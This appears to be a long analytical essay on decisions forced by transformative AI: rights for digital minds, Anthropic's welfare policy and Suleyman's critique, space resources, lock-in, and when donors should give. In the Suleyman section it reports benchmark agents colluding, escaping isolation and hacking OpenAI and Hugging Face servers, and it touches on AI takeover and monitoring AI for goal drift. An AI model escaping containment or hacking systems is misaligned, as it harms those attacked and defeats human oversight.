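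Property rights are much easier to handle than votes. If a mind splits $1 million among a million copies of itself, each copy gets a dollar, so copying makes it no richer. Copying causes a problem only for benefits that the law grants per head. A public dividend of $1,000 a year, for example, would pay those copies $1 billion a year in total. This is a good reason to treat economic rights separately from votes and to consider economic rights first.

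Economic rights might also make AI safer, because a system that can earn money, own property and sue has ways to pursue its goals without deceiving people or seizing power. But MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such rights would give AI systems more power to start with, which could make a takeover easier. They also acknowledge that concern for AI welfare might rule out some methods of keeping AI under control.

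### The dispute over model welfare in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it uses to train Claude. The company calls this a constitution too, though it governs a model's behaviour rather than a state. In it, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally. In February Anthropic held a "retirement interview" with an older model, Claude Opus 3, and gave it a blog because it had expressed a wish to keep sharing its thoughts.

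Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and in force since 12 November, added a rule against abusing its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the rule does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback or research on models, and Claude may end extreme conversations.

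This rule is far from a legal right because it binds only Anthropic's customers, Claude cannot enforce it in court, and the company revises the policy every year. Still, it shows that welfare rules can begin well before people agree about consciousness, and in a form that is easy to withdraw.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks Anthropic is making a dangerous mistake. Dastin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*, reports that he shares the company's concern with managing AI safely but objects to training Claude on ideas about its own consciousness and welfare. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, calls Anthropic's reasoning circular because the company trains Claude on a text that treats its moral status as an open question, so Claude's expressions of uncertainty about it are not evidence. He also objects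 to teaching Claude human-like traits and argues that consciousness probably depends on a living body.

The charge of circularity seems right, but it applies equally to a model whose developer has trained it to deny any inner life. Either model's statements about itself are very weak evidence of whether it has one. The biological argument is less convincing as a basis for policy, because Suleyman concedes that the science is unsettled but still states flatly that AIs are not conscious. He appears to leave some room for doubt elsewhere. *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Suleyman would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness. So he and Anthropic disagree partly about what to do before such evidence exists.

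His other main argument is that a system that thinks people are violating its rights may be impossible to contain. He cites an incident from earlier in 2026. About 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a benchmark, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and hacked into the servers of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suleyman asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them, which would plausibly be worse. But by his own account the agents had the simple objective of maximising their score, so AI systems can escape without any grievance. The incident does little to show whether recognising a system's interests would make it more rebellious, as he fears, or less, as the argument for economic rights implies.

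### Resources in the Solar System

Expansion into space would probably start with energy from the Sun and materials from the Moon and asteroids. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. If solar farms in space captured 0.1% of that output and turned a tenth of the captured energy into useful work, humanity would have more than a billion times as much energy as it uses now. The decision is who may take these resources and on what terms.

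Cheap launches and capable robots would force a decision about space. In a November 2026 podcast episode in *ForeWord*, Forethought's newsletter, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is flying. They also cover the advantages of going first, which include claiming scarce orbital slots, having more chances to learn from mistakes, and using machines in space to make equipment there instead of launching it from Earth. A country with a working factory on the Moon could build another for far less than a rival would spend on its first.

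Rivals could fight back by jamming or hacking spacecraft, or by attacking launch sites. But they might not see the need in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that one country could come to dominate the others through industry in space without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer in absolute terms.

### Other stars

A probe could settle another star system without carrying people, by bringing information and machinery that builds a settlement from local material. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. They also estimate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. At that speed, probes would reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade and most of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years.

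The energy figure is correct as a minimum. A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)*mc*², and at 99% of light speed γ is about 7.1, which gives 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules per kilogram. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so it would emit enough energy to launch 10 billion one-kilogram probes in about 14 seconds.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the fuller calculation in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to know why no aliens have reached us if travel between galaxies is so easy. They assume that solar collectors convert a third of the Sun's output and that launchers waste half the energy they receive, which would raise the 14 seconds to 86. They count 4.13 billion bright galaxies within reach at this speed, fewer than half of MacAskill and Moorhouse's 10 billion. They send 40 probes to each galaxy because dust would destroy most of the probes. The whole launch would take 24 minutes. The six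 hours in the title refers to a slower design, in which each probe weighs 15 tonnes and brakes with a fusion rocket.

A one-kilogram probe carries no rocket for slowing down. The expansion of the universe would slow it considerably over billions of years, but it would reach a nearby star long before then. To stop there, Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter design has to weigh 5 kilograms at launch to deliver a 30-gram payload. Launching and fuelling one would take at least 3.2 × 10¹⁸ joules, or about two days of the world's present energy use. By this measure, the first claim on another star would need far less than the full power of the Sun, but it would also need antimatter fuel, a launcher and a 30-gram machine that can copy itself, and nobody knows how to build any of these.

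Launching towards every galaxy is a much bigger project. Armstrong and Sandberg would dismantle Mercury to make the solar collectors. They would start with one square kilometre of panels and use the energy from each batch of collectors to mine material for the next. The job would take 31 years, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four. Much of that time comes from assuming that machines need five years to turn rock into working collectors. If they needed six months, the job would take five or six years by a rough calculation, which could fit inside a fast period.

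These calculations concern what physics permits, and Armstrong and Sandberg expected the necessary AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia. They consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. The number of probes needed per galaxy grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dangerous dust would raise the number from about 40 to hundreds of trillions. Missions to nearby stars in our own galaxy are more likely to succeed, although there is more dust between stars than between galaxies.

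A launch would be about as irreversible as anything people can do. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.4 light-years away, and a radio signal would get there only 16 days faster than a probe, so anyone who wanted to call the probe back before it arrived would have to send the signal within about two weeks of launch. Settled star systems also look easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of the stars might last indefinitely.

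### What a year's delay would cost

The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so the longer we wait, the fewer resources we can ever reach. One estimate puts the loss at 1 part in 10 billion of the reachable resources per year. A quick calculation gives a similar answer. Even at light speed, nothing sent today could reach beyond about 16.5 billion light-years, and this limit shrinks by roughly one light-year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or 2 parts in 10 billion.

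That is one or two galaxies a year, which is an enormous amount of material and a tiny share of the total. A century of negotiation would cost about 1 part in 100 million at the lower rate. Delay would have to last about 10 million years before the loss reached the one-thousandth threshold for a grand challenge. Even a very small chance of a better division of space would justify a long wait, unless waiting made some catastrophe more likely. (People alive today might still object, since they would miss whatever benefits expansion brought.)

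Any rush would therefore come from rivalry. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilisations that would all be content to leave the universe empty but cannot risk letting someone else take it. Each tries to launch first as a precaution, which looks like an attack to the others. States on Earth could reason the same way about asteroids long before anyone could reach a star.

### Where space law stands

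The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as their territory. It does not clearly settle whether a company may own what it mines there. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own resources they mine in space. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, also treat mining as compatible with the treaty. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would put mining under an international regime, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

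In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. A working group of the UN's space committee is due to propose principles on space resources in 2027, but these would be recommendations, not a treaty. They concern mining in the Solar System and would leave open who may settle other stars. The existing treaty is also easy to leave, since a country need only give one year's notice. In a period of rapid change, a year might be long enough to go from planning a mine to running one.

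### How each decision constrains the others

Space would supply the energy to run digital minds, so whoever controlled its resources could also control how many such minds existed. If each mind had a vote, a lead in space industry would become an electoral advantage. Digital rights would also affect space settlement, because the first residents of another star system would probably be digital. Whether they could own property would determine whether the system belonged to them or to an owner on Earth.

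The timings in this table are rough judgements based on the arguments above, and they assume that the fast period happens at all.

| Decision | Earliest plausible timing | How hard to undo | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command of automated governments and armies | Just before or soon after transformative AI | Very hard once one group has control | No |
| A world constitution | The first few years of the fast period | Very hard without rival states | Yes, if no country pulls far ahead |
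| Welfare rules for digital minds | Already begun in company policy | Easy now, harder once industries depend on digital labour | Not for long, if some systems can suffer |
| Property for digital minds | Early in the fast period | Hard once they hold much wealth | For a few years |
| Votes for digital minds | Whenever a legislature chooses | Very hard, because they could vote against repeal | Yes, though at a cost to any that deserve a vote |
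| Resources in the Solar System | A few years after capable robots | Hard, because early industry keeps growing | Only if rivals hold back too |
| Other stars | Late in the fast period, or decades after it | Almost impossible after launch | For thousands of years, if everyone waits |

The order of the decisions could change their outcome. Suppose a new constitution needs two-thirds of the vote, and 60 million of 100 million humans support it. It fails if only humans can vote. But if digital minds already have one vote per instance, 20 million copies of a single digital supporter are enough to pass it, and a million copies growing 25-fold a year would exceed that number within twelve months. If the constitution is settled first, the risk is that the humans who ratify it could give themselves a permanent veto over minds that later turn out to deserve a vote.

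## What it means for several hinges to become one period

Suppose people agree on a world constitution, decide whether digital minds can vote, and decide who owns the asteroids, all within five years of building the AI that made these questions urgent. Saying that the early and later hinges had collapsed into one would be natural, and could mean three different things.

Calendar collapse means that the decisions fall within the same few years. Causal collapse means that the first decision settles the later ones. Practical collapse means that the best use of resources is the same whichever decision someone cares about. The dispute between urgent and patient longtermists is about practical collapse. Forecasts of rapid AI progress are mostly evidence for calendar collapse, and further argument is needed to get from that to practical collapse.

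### How the three senses come apart

A country could hold referendums on its monarchy, a new railway and the sale of cannabis in a single year. This would be calendar collapse, but a vote to keep the king wouldn't settle whether to build the railway. The campaigners would also have no reason to spend their money on the same things. Supporters of the railway might pay for a survey of the route, while cannabis reformers might fund medical research.

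Suppose a colony's founding charter gives one family all the minerals under its soil. When miners find copper a century later, the family already owns it. This is causal collapse without calendar collapse, because the founding choice settled a question that nobody faced for a hundred years. There need not be practical collapse either. If the charter also established a church, a founder who cared about religious freedom would have fought over a different clause from one who cared about mineral wealth.

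In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have made a choice with this kind of reach. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AI-run institutions on the same values, an eighteenth-century document would help shape the very long run. But the founders left slavery unresolved, and it took a civil war to end it, so even a successful founding choice can leave large questions open.

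Practical collapse can also occur on its own. Two elections forty years apart may have no effect on each other, yet founding a good newspaper today could be the best way to improve each of them.

Causal collapse comes in degrees. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) counts a feature of the future as locked in once a well-informed observer would be much less uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run. By this definition, a feature can be locked in even if people are able to change it, as when rulers could give up power at any time but never will.

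MacAskill uses the same idea to estimate roughly how much this century matters. He expects its events to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI takeover. The best forecast anyone could make in 2100 would then have a correlation of about 0.58 (the square root of one third) with how good the future turns out to be. A third is a large share for one century, but it leaves two-thirds of the variance open, so the century's earliest decisions can't have settled everything.

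### Close together by which clock?

Whether a few years is a short time depends on how much happens in them, so identifying calendar collapse takes more than counting years, although it looks like the simplest of the three.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The underlying doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, but the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years because the change from farming was still incomplete. Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the period before, and each of the three periods produced between seven and ten doublings.

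Hanson combines an old economy *x* with a new one *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where a larger *a* makes the switch between them more sudden. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour and replaced it abruptly (*a* = 2.4). Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition from farming to industry has been slow (*a* = 0.094). The change could be abrupt if AI replaces the existing economy as farming replaced hunting, but if AI mostly makes existing industries more productive, the decisions it forces would probably be further apart.

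If the next growth mode sped up growth by the same factor as earlier ones did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson also considers a much slower case, in which output doubles every two years. Twenty doublings, which would increase output about a millionfold, would then take forty years. At 2.3 weeks each, they would take less than eleven months. Either period would contain more doublings than any human growth mode so far, including farming, which lasted thousands of years.

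Three modes are very few to extrapolate from. Hanson checked the model by fitting it to data up to 1900. It got the industrial growth rate almost exactly right but put the transition forty years too late, so it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century instead of 37-fold. This suggests the method predicts a new mode's growth rate better than its arrival date. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sees no strong reason for the modes to follow a regular pattern. But in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), he finds Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess and notes that the main rival model, continuous acceleration, also implies explosive growth this century.

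In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson later described how such an era might seem to the minds living through it. These minds are "ems", software copies of particular human brains. A typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, in an economy that doubles roughly every month. The era may last only a year or two, but it would seem to most of its inhabitants to last for millennia. A month would feel like about 83 years to a typical em, so the economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours does to us. Hanson expects ems to stay on Earth because trips to other planets would seem too long to them. A seven-month flight to Mars would feel like almost 600 years.

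Slow minds would have the opposite experience. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's middle estimate that the slowest emulations would run at one ten-billionth of human speed. A thousand years would feel to them like about three seconds, so they could miss every decision made during the fast period.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and ordinary AI has advanced much further than Hanson expected. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argued that it would take centuries to reach human level at past rates of progress. The arithmetic still applies to any software that can deliberate faster than people, although extra thinking time is worth less when the software has to wait for experiments or human replies.

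The time people need to deliberate is another measure of how long a period is. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner, and that problems arise when some things stay slow. A tenfold speed-up in technology is like keeping the last century's inventions on schedule while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

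| Clock | Time between two decisions made one calendar year apart |
|---|---|
| Calendar | One year |
| Economic growth | Half a doubling if output doubles every two years, 12 doublings if it doubles every month |
| AI thinking | 1,000 years for a mind at 1,000 times human speed |
| Human deliberation | One year of meetings, to cover ten years' worth of new technology if technology moves ten times as fast |

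The right way to measure time depends on the question. Returns on savings would probably follow economic growth, while a parliament can't work faster than its members. AI advisers could do centuries' worth of thinking between two votes that the voters experienced as part of one rushed season.

Risks can also look smaller when measured per em generation instead of per human year. A critique of Hanson's book at Econlib (2016) points out that even a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation would add up quickly for the humans. At a thousand times human speed, a 30-year generation takes 11 days, so there are about 33 in a year, and a 1% risk per generation adds up to about 28% a year. Hanson answers that ems might protect humans by keeping the same laws and institutions that keep peace among themselves. If so, the risk per generation could be far below 1%, but it would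 have to be tiny for humans to feel safe for decades.

### The argument for practical collapse

The case that all these hinges amount to one for practical purposes rests on four premises:

1. The technologies that force the decisions all arrive within a few years of transformative AI.
2. The means of making choices permanent arrive with them.
3. Rivals decide as soon as they can.
4. Nobody can usefully move resources between decisions that are so close together.

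The last of these depends on the case for saving money until the fast period. Even if all four are true, they don't quite establish practical collapse. They imply that people who care about different decisions should have their resources ready by the same date, but not that they should fund the same work. If money can't be moved from AI safety to space law in time, a donor who cares about space law has more reason to train space lawyers from the start.

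The argument therefore also needs a reason to think that one kind of work serves every decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe but reject a common view that would provide one. On this view, if people succeed in making superintelligence pursue the right goals, it will solve their other problems, and if they fail, they will have lost control of everything else anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject it partly because some of the decisions will come before anyone has a superintelligence they can trust.

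### Whether the technologies arrive together

In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of his longer essay, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. If it leads to explosive growth, he expects many of the technologies that could make choices last to arrive in quick succession. In the longer essay, he writes that their arrival could take "years or decades". Several decades would be fast by historical standards, but the decisions would still be far apart for anyone planning a career or a foundation.

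If AI speeds up every field equally, any two inventions stay the same number of economic doublings apart, so Hanson's doubling times can be used to estimate the gap between them. The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, so inventions that would come a century apart at today's pace are about 6.7 doublings apart. That gap shrinks to seven months if output doubles every month, but only to 13 years if it doubles every two years. Even Hanson's slow case would be extraordinary growth, but it might not produce calendar collapse.

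Fields will not all speed up equally, for the same reasons that experiments are a bottleneck. One reply is that people could put enormous effort into whichever technology they want. Hanson considers an extreme version of this reply on Overcoming Bias, in which a million ems, each 100 times as good as an average researcher, work on AI at a million times human speed. They would supply 100 billion times the effort of the thousand or so people he took to be working on AI, so three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

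Hanson objects that progress in a field grows more like the square root of the number of researchers. This alone hardly matters, because it only stretches the tenth of a second to about eight hours. His objection about cost is stronger. A million minds at a million times human speed cost at least as much to run as a trillion at normal speed, so the economy would have to grow a great deal before anyone could afford them, and people would be making other decisions while it grew. Hanson also argues that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and that fields depend on each other's discoveries. A country could therefore put all its resources into star probes and still have to wait for better materials and manufacturing.

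A post on the blog Multiplier gives a rough forecast of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. Ryan Greenblatt endorsed roughly 15% of the total importance falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These percentages combine uncertainty about when the decisions will happen with how spread out they will be, so they aren't necessarily evidence against calendar collapse. The forecast could look exactly the same if every decision were going to fall in a single year and nobody knew which.

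The lag between AI progress and the decisions is more informative. The blogger's reading of Greenblatt's views gives a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research by March 2031. If importance is spread evenly within each period, half of it comes by about the end of 2034, almost four years later. That delay would still fit inside a fast period.

The post then weights the periods by how much difference one person's work could make. Compared with work from 2029 to 2036, work before 2029 counts three times as much and later work counts a third as much. The share before 2029 rises from 15% to 44%, and the share after 2036 falls from 40% to 13%. The blogger says these weights are guesses, but they show how the best time to act could be the next few years even if the decisions are spread over a longer period.

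### Whether choices can become permanent so soon

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that AI could make choices last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that a dominant institution could then pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. To do so, it would have to preserve the goals, keep its AI systems loyal to them and prevent outside disruption.

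Writing preserves goals badly. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. But an institution could store a whole digital mind that understood its goals and consult it whenever a hard case came up. Keeping several copies would protect against corruption. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given period, independently of the others, then the chance that most of them are corrupted is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five. To keep the failures independent, the copies should be in different places, so that one earthquake can't destroy them all.

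Loyalty is harder to guarantee, because an AI system has to learn about the world and its goals may shift as it learns. The institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they reached the same judgement. Copies that had learned little could monitor copies that had learned a lot. If the institution was still worried, it could ban whole areas of philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption are solid, but are somewhat less sure that an institution could prevent its goals from drifting. Their argument also requires that people have already learned how to give AI systems the goals they intend.

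Immortal leaders might add less stability than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. But the economist Bryan Caplan thinks the death of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. If Sandberg's average is a better guide, most of the extra stability would have to come from dealing with rivals and rebels, which takes overwhelming power as well as AI.

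The premise is also that these means arrive with the other technologies. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that extremely stable institutions would be possible immediately after AGI, since building AI with sufficiently stable goals could take longer. The mechanisms also have different requirements. Using AI to enforce a constitution requires trustworthy AI and control of an army. Precisely rewriting a living person's preferences would take far better neuroscience than exists today, and holding a star system indefinitely requires reaching it first.

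But rulers may not need permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to last 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 5% chance of failure, the government has a 60% chance of surviving ten stages, which is over 10,000 years, and a 25% chance of surviving 27 stages, which is more than a billion. The result depends on each stage being twice as long as the last with no extra risk, which no government has come close to achieving. If a government could do this, the decisive moment could come well before the technology for permanent control exists. It would also be hard to recognise, because a government secure for only ten years would not look permanent.

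Several people doubt the broader idea of lock-in. Hanson objects in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and prevents any change. In the other, competition among many groups gradually selects the values that spread best. Only the first depends much on a particular decision in the fast period, because competition could take any length of time and might end the same way whatever people chose. A commenter on MacAskill's summary questioned another mechanism, saying that people's power to redesign themselves and their descendants would make societies less stable, not more. Karnofsky, too, picked out lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case that this is the most important century, calling his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*.

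*AGI and Lock-in* partly addresses Karnofsky's worry by showing in detail how a dominant institution could last. It helps much less with a world of many competing powers. The premise is therefore plausible if one group gets far ahead early, and doubtful otherwise.

### Whether rivals would wait

Even after a new technology makes a decision possible, someone still has to make it, and MacAskill gives several reasons to expect people in power to act quickly. New weapons and persuasive ideologies would threaten their position, and the surveillance that protects against these threats would also protect the rulers. If technology lets them live indefinitely, they have far more to gain from staying in power. Idealists might also hurry, since a democrat who declines to entrench democracy risks a later takeover by fascists.

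Even a small chance that a rival will act first can be enough reason for a state to act now. Suppose that waiting another year would improve the state's decision by *W*, but that with probability *q* a rival would act first and cause it a loss *L*. The state does better to act now if *qL* is greater than *W*. If the loss is 20 times the gain, any probability above 5% is enough. If the state prepares to act, a rival that notices will raise its own estimate of *q* and have more reason to act first.

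By the same calculation, rivals would have less reason to hurry if one country or alliance had pulled far ahead of the rest, because *q* would be close to zero. The leader might still secure its own position quickly, but it could leave other star systems alone for centuries and lose very little. A legislature deciding whether digital minds can vote also has less reason to hurry, since it loses little if another country decides first. The claim that rivals decide as soon as they can is most convincing for automated armies and for resources in the Solar System, though rivals could agree to delay those decisions too.

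Finnveden and colleagues give a reason for haste that doesn't depend on foreign rivals. If AI speeds up the social changes that lead to coups and wars, humans could live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Their leaders might then need a much more stable society just to survive to old age. But stability doesn't require settling everything. People unsure of what they wanted could act early to protect the conditions for a long debate, for example by banning certain weapons, and leave its outcome open.

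### How a likely collapse becomes an assumed one

Many longtermists write as though work done today can affect the world after transformative AI only by changing how the transition goes. Michael Aird, who researches longtermist priorities, asked Ajeya Cotra about this in 2021, when Cotra was forecasting AI progress at Open Philanthropy. Aird asked whether, if transformative AI arrives in 2050 and the transition is basically over by 2060, better institutional decision-making built up before 2050 could still do good after 2060 for reasons unrelated to the transition.

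Aird thought it could, by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. Countries, religions and political systems from before the revolution lasted for decades or centuries after it. People who campaigned early for democracy or against slavery probably had good, foreseeable effects on the industrial world, though they did little to change how industrialisation happened. Knowing where the revolution was coming would have helped them, because they could have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful.

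Cotra's first intuition was that lock-in is the most compelling reason to expect a predictable effect beyond several hundred years. One example was a space probe carrying instructions for creating a valuable kind of digital life, with error correction to stop the instructions from drifting. Cotra suggested that people act as if they can't influence anything after transformative AI because they expect AI to speed up research so much that technology like this follows very soon. On that view, the transition is the last chance to affect what gets locked in.

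Aird broadly agreed but thought that many people had unknowingly oversimplified in two ways. They treated the most compelling reason for long-lasting influence as the only one, and so overlooked other ways to affect later lock-in, such as building political systems that last. They also treated a substantial chance that lock-in technology follows quickly as a near certainty. Aird still wanted lock-in before or around the transition to receive more longtermist resources than anything else, but not all of them.

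The objection about rounding up is a good one, because the case for collapse depends on four premises all being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. The premises are not independent, because very fast AI progress would make all of them more likely, so the true figure would be higher than 41%. There could still be a large chance that some important decision comes later and separately.

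The Industrial Revolution is weaker support for Aird's view, because nobody in 1800 could have built an institution that enforced its founders' wishes forever. Such institutions, if they become possible, could preserve or erase the effects of earlier political work, depending on who builds them.

### Why order matters inside a short period

The outcome of several decisions can depend on their order even if people make them all in one afternoon. Suppose three equally large blocs must choose between dividing space equally, auctioning it and leaving it untouched. The first bloc prefers division, then auction, then leaving it untouched. The second prefers auction, then leaving it untouched, then division. The third prefers leaving it untouched, then division, then auction. By two votes to one, division beats auction, auction beats leaving space untouched, and leaving it untouched beats division.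 If the delegates first vote on division against auction and then put the winner against leaving space untouched, space is left untouched. If they start with auction against leaving it untouched and then put the winner against division, division wins. The blocs' preferences are the same in both cases, so the chair can choose the result by setting the order of the votes.

The order of decisions also affects how much help people have with each one. Suppose a government has to decide who commands its automated army one month before it has a superintelligence it can trust, and has to decide on space law one month after. The decisions are only two months apart, but the government has to make the first without the superintelligence's advice. If the superintelligence thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, it could spend the equivalent of 83 years on space law before the second.

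Power and wealth also carry over from one decision to the next. MacAskill points out that finders keepers would give the stars to whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A country that gained control of most automated industry in March could outbid everyone for the stars in June. A limit on how much any one bidder could own would have to be set before the auction, and would be much easier to agree on before March, while nobody knew who the richest bidder would be.

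## Whether to give money now or hold it for the fast period

The argument for practical collapse assumes that nobody can usefully move resources between decisions that come close together. Money is easier to move than skills or institutions, so it is a good test of that premise. In 2026 several longtermists argued over a closely related question, whether large donors should give most of their money before the fast period or keep it invested until the period begins.

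### A rule for holding

Holding a dollar is better than giving it now if

*G* × *p* × *m* > 1

Here *G* is the factor by which the investment grows, *p* is the chance that the money keeps its worth and purpose, and *m* is the good an extra dollar does later divided by the good it does now. Suppose the money grows tenfold and *p* is one half. Then *G* × *p* is 5, and holding is better if a later dollar does more than a fifth as much good as one given today. With hundredfold growth and the same *p*, the threshold falls to a fiftieth.

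The value of *m* depends on how influential the later time is and on how much other people are giving by then, because early donors tend to take the best opportunities.

Because the three numbers are correlated, a donor has to multiply them within each possible future before taking the average. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI boom. In the boom, investments grow 19-fold, but a later dollar does only a twentieth as much good. Without the boom, nothing changes. A held dollar then does 0.95 times as much good as a given one in the boom and exactly as much without it, so holding is slightly worse on average. Taking the averages first would make holding look about five times as good as giving, because average growth is tenfold and a later dollar does on average about half as much good.

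### Why MacAskill and Davidson would wait

In a Forethought podcast episode, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect money to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. A tenfold gain requires a return of 26% a year over ten years, or more than doubling the money every year over three. One reader of Manifund's reply objected that anyone who could reliably foresee such gains ought to start a trading firm. That is a good reason to doubt any particular forecast, but a donor who thinks a tenfold gain is only fairly likely still has a reason to hold.

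MacAskill and Davidson also argue that donors should not treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline. They would spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, largely because AI could then do work that now depends on scarce staff. Today it is surprisingly hard to turn money into results. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Unlike an excellent human engineer, an excellent AI researcher could work for everyone who can pay for the computing power.

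Philanthropy has a similar shortage. In the Asterisk conversation *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that rich donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to spend everything in their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff. They can usually achieve only two of the three. A foundation that used AI for most of its work might achieve all three.

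Intellectual work would also become cheap compared with everything else. If the price of AI work keeps falling tenfold a year, even a dollar kept in cash will buy ten times as much of it a year later. MacAskill and Davidson expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions do. They would have AI systems work on problems such as defence against engineered diseases, information security, and neglected theoretical fields like population ethics.

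They would not stop giving altogether. MacAskill thinks the best spending now is often whatever will let a donor give more, faster and better, once the explosion begins. He puts today's good opportunities at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to Manifund, a draft of his suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029.

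### Other people's money

Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, thinks the right figure is 30–50%. Its main argument is that later giving will be crowded. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and have promised to give, but could not easily sell when Manifund wrote its reply in August 2026. (Anthropic has since gone public.) If a donor who waits profits from AI shares, these people will profit too.

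In Manifund's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding. If the donor waits, the money grows tenfold to $10 billion. But another $100 billion a year in potential funding is held in the same kind of shares, and it also grows tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. The donor then supplies 1% of the funding instead of 50%. If a donor's impact is proportional to their share, the later period would have to be about 50 times as influential for waiting to have the same impact. If there is a 50% chance that the money keeps its value and purpose, the later period would have to be 100 times as influential.

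The investment return does not affect this result. The factor of 50 is the growth in total giving, from $2 billion to $100 billion a year at today's share prices. If AI shares rose a hundredfold instead of tenfold, everyone's money would grow together and the factor would still be 50. Holding increases a donor's share of total giving only if their investments do better than those of other AI donors.

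The result depends heavily on the $100 billion figure. In Asterisk's conversation, Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at roughly $400 billion. Spending 10% of that a year, or $40 billion, would reduce Manifund's factor from 50 to about 20. Reich doubts that donors will give so quickly, because rich people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At 1%, new giving would be $4 billion a year, or $40 billion after tenfold growth. The patient donor's $10 billion would then be a fifth of the total, and the later period would need to be only 2.5 times as influential.

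Crowding is a bigger problem in a small field that new donors are likely to favour, such as AI safety, than in charity as a whole. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity. If all of that counted as competing money, $1 billion given now would be 0.17% of the total, and $10 billion given later would be about 0.6% of $1.6 trillion. Holding the money would therefore make the donor's share almost four times as large.

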